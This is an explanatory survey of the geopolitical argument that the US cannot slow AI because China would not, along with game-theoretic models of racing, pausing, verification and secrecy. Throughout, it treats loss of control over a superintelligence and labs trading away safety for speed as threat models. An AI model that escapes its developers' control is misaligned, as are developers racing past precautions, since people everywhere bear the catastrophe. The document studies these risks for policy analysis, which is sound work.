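# The geopolitical race argument against slowing AI: its effects on restraint, secrecy and public caution

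## What the race argument says

The race argument is that a state must not slow its development of artificial intelligence (AI), because a rival would carry on and gain a dangerous lead. The two states are nearly always the United States and China. JD Vance, the US Vice President, gave a short version in May 2025 in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance answered that he did not know. He said that part of the problem was an arms race, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves enslaved to AI that China controlled.

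Others make the argument with less doubt. In 2023 a Microsoft executive told a reporter that Americans should first ask, "if the US slows down, do we believe China will slow down as well?", and made clear that the answer was no. Robert Wright's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, published in Nonzero, quotes the remark to argue against it, names the reasoning "Because China" and calls it a standard reply to anyone who wants AI regulated or halted. The reply is still common. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China, as Qi reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026).

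### The four premises

Written out, the argument rests on four claims:

1. The rival will not slow down.
2. A state that slows while its rival carries on will lose its lead.
3. Losing the lead is worse than the added risk of moving fast.
4. Neither side could check whether the other was keeping an agreement to slow down together.

Without the claim about checking, the race argument is a case only against slowing alone, because two governments that both feared the technology could still agree to slow it together. A state might have reason to slow without waiting for anyone if any one of the other three claims were dropped.

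The claim that the rival will not slow is about how it would respond if America slowed, which people easily confuse with how fast it is going now. Wright, following a column by Ezra Klein, objected that China had just released AI rules far more restrictive than anything America or Europe had in mind. That may be so, but China could still decline to slow further because Americans had. The Microsoft executive claimed only that Chinese institutions would not slow "simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly", which is easy to believe. Late in 2026 Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the Chinese state, rejected American calls to slow down, saying "Development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He and his fellow panellists nonetheless saw room for the two countries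 to cooperate on safety. Some Americans hold a much stronger view, which needs its own evidence, that China is itself racing for the most powerful AI possible and would refuse any deal.

The next claim is that the US has only a short lead in *frontier models*, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A country's lead is the distance between its best models and its rival's, usually stated in months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", as saying that the US is "only six to nine months ahead", so that "every month counts". If the lead is eight months and the rival's speed never changes, a complete halt uses up the lead in eight months, and running at half speed uses it up in sixteen.

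The argument's weak point is its assumption that the rival would keep its pace if the leader slowed down. Chinese companies have much less *compute*, the computing power available to train and run AI models, than American ones. They make up part of the difference by training on the outputs of stronger American models, which is called *distillation*, and by borrowing methods that American companies have already proven. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. If the comparison is right, slowing the leader also slows the follower, and the lead shrinks by less than it would if the follower kept its pace.

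It is also unclear how large a lead the US would need before it could slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington this question and getting no clear answer. One reason, according to Qian, is that people look well beyond frontier models. They also count China's talent, data and electricity, and its success in selling AI, spreading it through the economy and publishing models with *open weights*, meaning trained parameters that anyone can run and modify. A country that leads at the frontier can always find something else in which it is behind, so "get ahead first" becomes a permanent objection to slowing.

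### Why losing the lead might be worse

The race argument depends mostly on the claim that losing the lead is worse than moving fast, and people hold that claim in two quite different forms.

In one version of the race argument, the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI might gain a *decisive advantage*, a technological lead large enough to let it impose its will on rivals. That AI could be *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, or *superintelligence*, which far exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Along the way, AI systems might take over the work of building better AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and progress could then become very fast. On PBS, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, described one scenario for policy to consider, in which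 the first country to reach superintelligence keeps an enduring advantage because the other finds it so hard to catch up.

Accounts of the race differ, however, on how capable an AI must be to reach the finish line. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin describes a Washington narrative about a race to reach AGI first, and he takes AGI to mean AI as smart as the average person. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the threshold at the level of the most competent humans. Graylin's interviewer doubted that there was a finish line at all, since nobody can really say who won the electricity race.

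Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, defend the other form of the argument, which depends on neither a finish line nor superintelligence. In what they call a definite race, such as a marathon, winning is permanent and it hardly matters who led at the halfway mark. In an indefinite race no result is final, so being behind at any moment is dangerous. Their example is the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which either side could always answer a new battleship with another. They think AI is also an indefinite race. If China drew level even briefly, and its leaders did not expect the parity to last, they might conclude that they had to attack Taiwan then or lose the chance. A Chinese lead in AI could also compound into a much larger economy, and Prasad and Welch argue from the Second World War that economic size decides long wars.

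But they say America should extend its lead unless fears about the safety of AI "become overwhelming". The premise is therefore a comparison of two risks. Let *p* be how much slowing raises the chance that the rival takes the lead, and *H* the harm if it does. Let *q* be how much speed raises the chance of a catastrophe with AI, and *C* the harm of that catastrophe. Racing is the better choice only if *pH* is greater than *qC*. Vance's word "enslaved" implies that *H* is enormous. But *C* may be even larger if the catastrophe is that humans lose control of a superintelligence, because that would harm the winner of the race as well as the loser.

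Rendall and colleagues question both sides of this comparison. They observe that at most one country can win and that it may not be the United States, so racing may do less to keep the rival from taking the lead than its advocates assume. A race also raises the risk of war, because each side may fear that the balance of power is about to shift permanently. They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could reason the same way about AI, accepting a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Wright made the simpler objection that America would have lost to China by hurrying if AI threw American society into chaos while China stayed stable.

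Some advocates of racing deny that there is a trade-off between speed and safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that racing now would make it possible to slow down later, because a healthy lead would give America time to spend on safety at the most dangerous stage. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes America would really choose to use its lead that way, and that China would do nothing while America pulled away.

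### Whether an agreement could hold

The remaining problem is *verification*, or checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but AI offers nothing so easy to count, and Rendall and colleagues add that current measures of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Governments might also refuse to accept as much monitoring as a treaty required. And because methods of building AI keep improving, widely available hardware may eventually be enough to build a superintelligence, so inspectors might lose the ability to verify an agreement that they could verify at first.

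Some hawks are still open to a deal with China. In written testimony to a US House committee, Beall (2025) wanted America to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but still thought that "maybe there could be a deal" on superintelligence if both sides had adequate verification. He wrote that the race for superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency channel with Chinese officials in November 2026, though earlier talks had produced few tangible results. None of these items would limit how fast either side builds, so even successful talks would not test the hardest part of verification.

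### Pausing, pacing and holding back

"Slowing down" covers several policies. A *pause* is a temporary or open-ended halt to training more capable models. A *moratorium* is a pause imposed by a rule. The best-known proposal, a 2023 open letter, called for every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. *Pacing* means deliberately running frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it, for instance by limiting compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. With *delayed release*, companies keep building as fast as before but hold finished models back longer for testing. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing because capabilities grow just as fast.

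The race argument applies with very different force to a pause, pacing and delayed release. It is strongest against an open-ended pause by one country, since any finite lead eventually runs out. With pacing, the dispute is over how much to slow down, and even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and the best-known advocate of pacing, accepts that the size of the lead sets the limit. Delayed release costs the companies sales, but it also leaves foreign followers with fewer new models to learn from. Johnson's remark was about a moratorium, so someone could agree with it fully and still favour pacing.

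### Arms races and the security dilemma

Vance spoke of an arms race, as officials often do. Strictly, an *arms race* is a competition in which each state builds up mainly in response to the other's build-up. *Race framing* is a much looser term that means describing AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win. The White House used race framing when it called its AI plan "Winning the Race", but the title doesn't show that there is an arms race. China might be developing AI for its own economic reasons, at a speed it would have chosen whatever the United States did.

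The usual explanation for such races is the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Washington might speed up only because it fears falling behind. Beijing cannot see that motive, but it does see a rival restricting China's chip supply and talking of dominance, so it speeds up too. Washington then takes this as proof that it was right to hurry. Rendall and colleagues fear that China, which may not be racing to superintelligence now, could feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. The claim that the rival will not slow down would then have come true because people acted on it.

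Suspicion can also undermine restraint. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed for the state-run Global Times saw the American proposal to slow down and the American refusal to do so as the same attempt to contain China. Still, the security dilemma explains a race only between states that mainly want to be safe. If one wants to dominate the other regardless, reassuring it achieves nothing, and the race argument is much stronger.

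### Whose race, and for what

AI companies would race even without geopolitical rivalry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, investors and staff. In China, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance compete with one another and with start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, so "China" in the race argument stands for both a government and a whole industry. The commercial and national rivalries are easy to confuse because companies invoke the national one. The host of a Carnegie Endowment discussion in November 2025 described business leaders who argue that America will fall behind and lose to China unless it urgently lifts regulation. They may well believe this, but they also gain from lighter regulation at home, whichever country is ahead.

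A government can bind all the companies in its territory at once, so that none loses to a domestic competitor by being careful, but no authority can bind the United States and China in the same way. One way to separate commercial pressure from national rivalry is to imagine that China's AI industry disappeared overnight. Any hurry that remained in America would come from the companies.

A race for military systems is also distinct from a race for general capability. Military AI includes systems that pick targets or speed up a commander's decisions. Most of it is built for one kind of task, so restraint in military AI need not affect frontier models. Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent, though no written statement from the talks included it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree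 on human control of military SI* reports the agreement and uses "SI" to mean AI in general, not superintelligence in the sense above. An army could keep such a promise while companies in the same country trained more capable models. The two races overlap mostly because a general system could help with cyberattacks, weapons research and war production, so people who care only about military power still care who leads at the frontier.

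### Three effects

Critics say the race argument affects how states behave in three ways, most directly by leading them to refuse restraint they might otherwise have accepted. Game models can show under what assumptions refusing is rational, and the history of nuclear and biological weapons shows what rivals did in comparable positions. Policy documents, disputes over AI laws and the 2026 debate about slowing down show who uses the argument and against what, while estimates of the lead help in judging how much a state would lose by slowing down. With all of this evidence, it is hard to tell whether the argument changed a decision, because a legislator may cite China against a bill he would have opposed anyway.

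Another charge is that racing rewards secrecy. Rendall and colleagues expect this, and worry that secrecy will prevent the public from debating the risks properly. The relevant evidence comes from models of what rivals know about each other, the conduct of past weapons programmes, and the record of what AI companies and governments publish and withhold. Companies kept trade secrets long before anyone spoke of an AI race, so growing secrecy alone does not show that racing is the cause.

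The last charge against the race argument is that it makes public caution look like national weakness. In September 2026 Trump likened critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said he wanted America to stay ahead of China, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Such speeches, and the language of disputes over AI laws, show what politicians expect to persuade people. Testing whether this language does persuade them requires opinion polls or, better still, survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same policy and compare the answers.

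## Game models of when states race and when they pause

Comparing *pH* with *qC* treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but America's and China's best speeds may each depend on how fast the other goes. Game theory is the mathematics of such interdependent choices. A game model can show what a government would have to believe about the risks and rewards for racing to be its best choice, though it cannot predict what China will do.

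### Richardson's arms race equations

The best-known early model of an arms race contains no choices at all. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, wrote it down in 1919. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two countries, or what they spend on them. Then:

*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = lx − by + h*

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's armaments are growing. In the first equation, *ky* is the country's reaction to its rival's weapons, *ax* is how much the cost of its own weapons slows its buildup, and *g* is everything else that makes it arm or disarm, such as grievance or ambition. The second equation works the same way. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes *k* and *l* as measures of mutual fear and *a* and *b* as "internal brakes".

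The build-up settles at a steady level if *ab* is greater than *kl*, that is, if the brakes outweigh the fears. Suppose two countries have equal armaments. If *k* and *l* are 1, *a* and *b* are 2, and *g* and *h* are 1, the equations reduce to *dx/dt* = 1 − *x*, so both countries drift towards a level of 1 and stay there. If instead *k* and *l* are 2, *a* and *b* are 1, and *g* and *h* are −1, each country is content and would disarm if it were alone. The equations then become *dx/dt* = *x* − 1, so both countries disarm completely if they start below a level of 1, but arm without limit if they start even slightly above it, although neither wants anything from the other.

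Some evidence suggests that real countries behave like this. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Lewis F Richardson* mentions statistical studies in which models of this kind describe the military spending of India and Pakistan well. But Smith points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that nobody can test the equations without first deciding what their variables refer to. For AI, *x* could be spending on data centres, the amount of compute or the ability of the best model, and these might give different answers.

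Richardson's equations also make it hard to claim both that AI is an arms race and that an American slowdown would have no effect on China. If *l* is zero, China builds at its own pace whatever America does. It would then ignore an American slowdown, as the race argument claims, but there would be no arms race in the strict sense, because China would not be reacting to America. If *l* is large, there is an arms race, and China would build more slowly if America did. One could answer that fear works like a ratchet, so that China speeds up when America does but never slows down again. That would be an additional assumption, which is not in Richardson's equations.

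Richardson's model has no finish line either, so it suits an indefinite race, like the one Prasad and Welch describe, better than a race to superintelligence.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People who say that rivals cannot help racing usually have the *prisoner's dilemma* in mind. In its original form, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both stayed silent. The table below shows the same game as a choice between pausing and racing, with America's payoff first in each cell and China's second. The numbers are illustrative.

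| Prisoner's dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for America in both cases, and China can reason in the same way. They both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had paused. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

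In a *trust dilemma*, each side still prefers to race if the other races, but prefers to pause if the other pauses. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits catches nothing.

| Trust dilemma | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
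| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here America gets 10 if both it and China pause, but only 2 if it races while China pauses. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

These payoffs come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). The paper's table seems to list the column player's payoff first. If the row player's came first, pausing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.

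Suppose the chance that China will pause is *r*. For America, pausing is then worth 10*r* and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), so pausing is better if *r* is above one in nine. This threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If pausing alone meant falling under China's control, and were worth −10 instead of 0, America would need to be about 58% sure that China would pause. People who agree that AI is a trust dilemma can therefore still disagree about whether America should trust China to pause.

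### RAND's condition for a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models when AI development fits each of the two games. Two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline speed and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. It receives *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, war or an AI that nobody controls.

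A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its own chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it costs *c*. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a trust dilemma, which they call a coordination game, if *c* is the larger. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating is then worth 1.6, and an agreement to hold back could last only if the shared cost were higher than that.

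In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. This follows from the assumption that a second country adds no danger by accelerating, so *c* is already lost once the rival has started. The assumption is questionable, and Abraham and colleagues list it among those that future work might change. If the second country added more than 1.6 to the expected harm in the example, it would do better to hold back even while its rival accelerated.

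The model also helps explain why being second matters so much. Distillation and open weights let followers obtain cheaply what the leader paid to develop, which raises *B* and reduces the prize for coming first. Abraham and colleagues accept that being second might even be better than being first, which would change their results.

Countries make most real decisions about AI repeatedly, so the paper also models a game with many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each. Cooperation can survive in this game even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that countries gain more before AGI arrives by developing at the baseline speed together than either would by accelerating alone. In the example above, with *c* set at 1, cheating is worth 0.6 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, baseline development needs to be worth only about 0.07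 more per round than cheating. If the chance is 50%, it needs to be worth 0.6 more. Restraint is therefore harder when countries believe AGI is close.

In the meantime, though, going slower probably earns AI companies less, because they make money by releasing stronger models than their competitors. When AGI seems distant, these profits can make cooperation fail even where the eventual danger would be enough on its own to discourage racing.

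Repetition also allows punishment, since each country can threaten to accelerate for good if the other ever does. The threat works only if the country making it can detect cheating and AGI doesn't arrive before the punishment can hurt. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, is less hopeful about repeated play. In his basic model the two countries end up sabotaging each other, and repeated play makes the competition worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike. He finds conditions that could favour cooperation only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

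### Whether superintelligence is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman make a stronger claim than Abraham and colleagues. They think that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence should conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They take two assumptions from advocates of racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which would require a sudden leap in power and a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival.

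They derive three dangers from these assumptions. If China believed an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the technology could defeat a superpower's army, its creators could not expect to survive losing control of it. And if America did keep control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over other Americans, which would threaten the democracy the race was supposed to protect. A government that took all three dangers seriously would rather see nobody build superintelligence than win a race to it.

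However, they give an example in which a state facing these dangers still races. Suppose America is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. America builds because that is the smaller risk. Holding back would make sense only if it reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. A joint pause might do that, but a pause by America alone might not.

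How powerful superintelligence would be is also a separate question from how likely its builders are to lose control of it, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that likelihood. In the RAND inequality, a more powerful AI raises both the value of winning, *A* − *B*, and the harm of a disaster, which is part of *c*. If both double, the comparison comes out the same, so the result depends on how likely the disaster is. An advocate of racing can believe that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and still think that its builders would probably control it.

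In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender could use decoys and other delivery systems and the attacker could never rehearse. If he is right, nuclear deterrence would survive, losing the race would be less terrible than advocates of racing fear, and China would have less reason to bomb American data centres. But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that fear of such a strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were impossible.

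Katzke and Futerman are fairly confident that states could check compliance with an agreement, and they say imperfect checks would be enough because both sides gain so much from a pause. They draw on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's theory that arms control works best for technologies whose military uses are easy to tell apart from civilian ones and that are not deeply integrated into the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would fit this description because it would need enormous data centres, although they accept that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about AI as a whole. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because inspectors would have to look into both military and commercial secrets.

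### How likely a catastrophe has to be

The philosophy teacher who wrote *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* turns the dispute into a simple calculation. Suppose that winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe costs *D*, and whoever builds superintelligence causes a catastrophe with probability *q*. If neither side builds it, nothing changes and both get zero. When the rival pauses, pausing is better than building if *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, which happens when

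*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, its probability must be above 50% for a state to prefer pausing to racing. That threshold falls to 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued online that deterrence between AI powers fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". He reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that had paused could not retaliate once its rival succeeded.

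The harm of losing does not appear in the formula. Fear of a Chinese victory, however strong, can't by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because no one loses when both sides pause. But the more a state fears losing, the surer it must be that its rival will pause before it does the same. Suppose *q* is 20%, *W* is 1, *D* is 9, and each side is equally likely to win if both build. If losing is as bad as winning is good, America should pause once it is 44% sure that China will. If losing is five times as bad, it must be 71% sure. Ash's warning about a rival who builds in secret is therefore still a good one, but it is an argument about trust.

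### The model by Roussel and colleagues

The most detailed of these models is in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026), which aims to show that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter and a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. However, the mathematics is easy to check, and much of the paper's interest lies in how its conclusion changes with the assumptions.

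Two states choose between pausing and racing, and five quantities determine what happens:

- *Winner's advantage* (*W*) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- *Cost of lost control* (*C*) is the harm of an uncontrolled superintelligence, compared with a safe win, which is worth 1.
- *Safety* (*s*) is the chance that a winner's superintelligence is safe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.
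- *Uncertainty* (*σ*) determines how far luck can overcome a lead.
- *Capability gap* (*Δ*) is the size of the lead.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*Δ*/*σ*)), which is 50% when the states are level and rises with the lead *Δ*. A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, because skipping safety work saves time. With *s* = 0.85 and *σ* = 0.1, *B* is 1.5, which raises the racing state's chance of beating a level rival from 50% to 82%.

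Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both choose the same. The appendix shows that it should pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

and pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (*e*^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

The following figures are calculations from these two formulas with *W* = 1, the case in which the winner takes everything.

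| | Pauses if the rival pauses, from *C* = | Pauses even if the rival races, from *C* = |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, when level | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader, *Δ* = 0.2 | any *C* (the formula gives −0.38) | 1.35 |
| Follower, *Δ* = 0.2 | 3.56 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four outcomes. In the first, both states race because neither fears a catastrophe enough to pause. In the second, "Trust", each would pause if it could rely on the other to do the same. In "Safe Harmony", the danger is so great that both pause even without that assurance. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower races, hoping to overtake it.

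For level rivals, the type of game depends on *C*. At *C* = 1 it is a prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 2 it is a trust dilemma, in which a mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each state and racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.45. Because that difference is small and a state that pauses alone does badly, each state would need to be about 79% sure that the other would pause before pausing itself. At *C* = 5, being 20% sure would be enough. These figures, which are also calculations, support Katzke and Futerman's view that checking can be imperfect, but only when states think a catastrophe would be much worse than the minimum needed to make a pause stable.

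When one state has a lead, the leader can do best to pause even while the follower races. At *Δ* = 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both race. With *C* = 2, it does best to pause whatever the follower does. If the follower races, pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning to 62% but cuts the risk of a catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because only the follower's superintelligence would then be dangerous. The follower races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Above *C* = 3.56, the follower would prefer to pause as well.

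A smaller prize also makes a pause easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, as it might if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would hold, a mutual pause between evenly matched rivals becomes stable at *C* = 0.81. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the threshold to 0.76. Roussel and colleagues interpret *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their equations the two rivals' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it. A larger *σ* only makes a lead or a burst of speed count for less.

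### What the "moratorium" means

When both states pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, the race still ends and one of them safely wins. With *W* = 1, the other still loses everything. This moratorium is closer to pacing than to a ban, because both sides keep racing but take full precautions, which the model assumes remove all the risk.

It also makes the fear of losing matter much more than it did in the philosophy teacher's model, where a pause meant that nobody won. In the earlier example, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9, which gives *C* = 4 on Roussel and colleagues' scale, and a mutual pause between level rivals is stable. If losing is worth −5 instead, *C* falls to 0.67 and both states race. In the essay, the same change only raised the confidence that a state needed. A state that dreads defeat thus has more reason to accept an agreement that prevents anyone from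 winning than one that only makes the contest safer.

The model also seems to understate how much a state loses by pausing. A state that pauses loses a fixed 0.15 of capability, so a leader with a gap of 0.2 can pause and still be ahead. A real halt sets a state back further the longer it lasts. Roussel and colleagues admit that a model with many moves would be more realistic. In such a model, the leader might pause for a while and then resume when the follower got close.

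The models also treat each state as a single person with one set of preferences. In the United States, elections every four years may make presidents care more about quick results than about distant risks, as the paper acknowledges. Company executives also have their own interests. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might gain many extra years of life by building it soon. That person could favour racing even if the country would be better off pausing.

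Above all, nobody has measured *C*. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But people can become more concerned because they think a catastrophe is more likely, even if they don't think it would be any worse. In the model, a higher probability would change *s*, not *C*. The 15% risk comes from surveys of AI researchers about bad outcomes in general, which did not cover how much of that risk a pause would remove.

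### The best reply for racing

An advocate of racing can accept this mathematics and still reject a pause, most simply by holding that *C* is low. Because Roussel and colleagues give losing a value of zero when the winner takes everything, *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat. Someone who thought life under Chinese domination would be almost as bad as extinction would put *C* close to zero, and racing would then be the right choice for evenly matched rivals. Many people would find that comparison extreme, but no model can settle it because it is a judgement about values.

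An advocate of racing could also argue that the risk is smaller than 15%. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave the same boost in speed, then by the same formula a mutual pause between level rivals would be stable only if *C* were at least about 6.8. The advocate would still have to explain why a catastrophe would be less than seven times as bad as the difference between winning and losing, which is difficult if the catastrophe is human extinction.

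Sarah Kreps questions whether slower development is safer. She argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate. She suggests that a faster, more open race might shorten this period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument also depends on states being open with each other, which they may not want to be while racing. The models above assume that racing adds risk, and Abraham and colleagues say that their results might change if it didn't.

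In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) disputes the race argument, saying that going fast is not clearly good even for someone who cares only about their own interests. She compares the AI companies to chess champions playing aggressively, who look as if they are in a tournament whether or not they are. Hurrying shows what countries and companies believe about the payoffs, but those beliefs may be wrong.

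The hardest case for supporters of a pause is a rival that doesn't share their fear. Most of these models give both sides the same view of the danger, a limitation that Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose America puts *C* at 5 and China puts it at 1. If they are level, China races whatever America does, and America does better by racing too. One unafraid state is enough to start the race, and persuading Americans that AI is dangerous would not stop it. This is the best version of the reply Leopold Aschenbrenner gave in 2024, when he called a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could easily break out of it.

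Even then, an unafraid rival does not always justify racing. If America led by 0.2 in the same example, China would still race, but America would do better to pause, because its own haste would be the main danger. So the reply is strongest when the two countries are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues give *Δ* no unit, and nobody has worked out whether a lead of six to nine months is closer to 0.2 or to zero.

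## Models of secrecy and what rivals know

Governments can also be wrong about the size of the lead. Most of the models above assume that each side knows how strong the other is, but real states hide some of their capabilities and have to guess at their rivals'. Critics say that racing rewards this secrecy. Secrecy does not necessarily make a race more dangerous, however, since in some models rivals take greater risks when they know more about each other.

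### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster and every team gets a payoff of 0.

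A safe win is worth 1. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, so at *e* = 1 losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so skill counts for more than recklessness when *µ* is large.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, or *ε*/2. But in the half of cases where it wins, a disaster is more likely by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The team gains nothing, so both teams take every precaution and there is no disaster.

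If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/2. Stronger teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway and have a lot to lose from a disaster. A weak team seldom wins, so it has little to lose by being reckless.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, only the gap between those capabilities matters. The weaker team gets nothing unless it wins, so it would drop every precaution if that put it ahead. To prevent this, the stronger team must keep its safety level no higher than the gap.

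The table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

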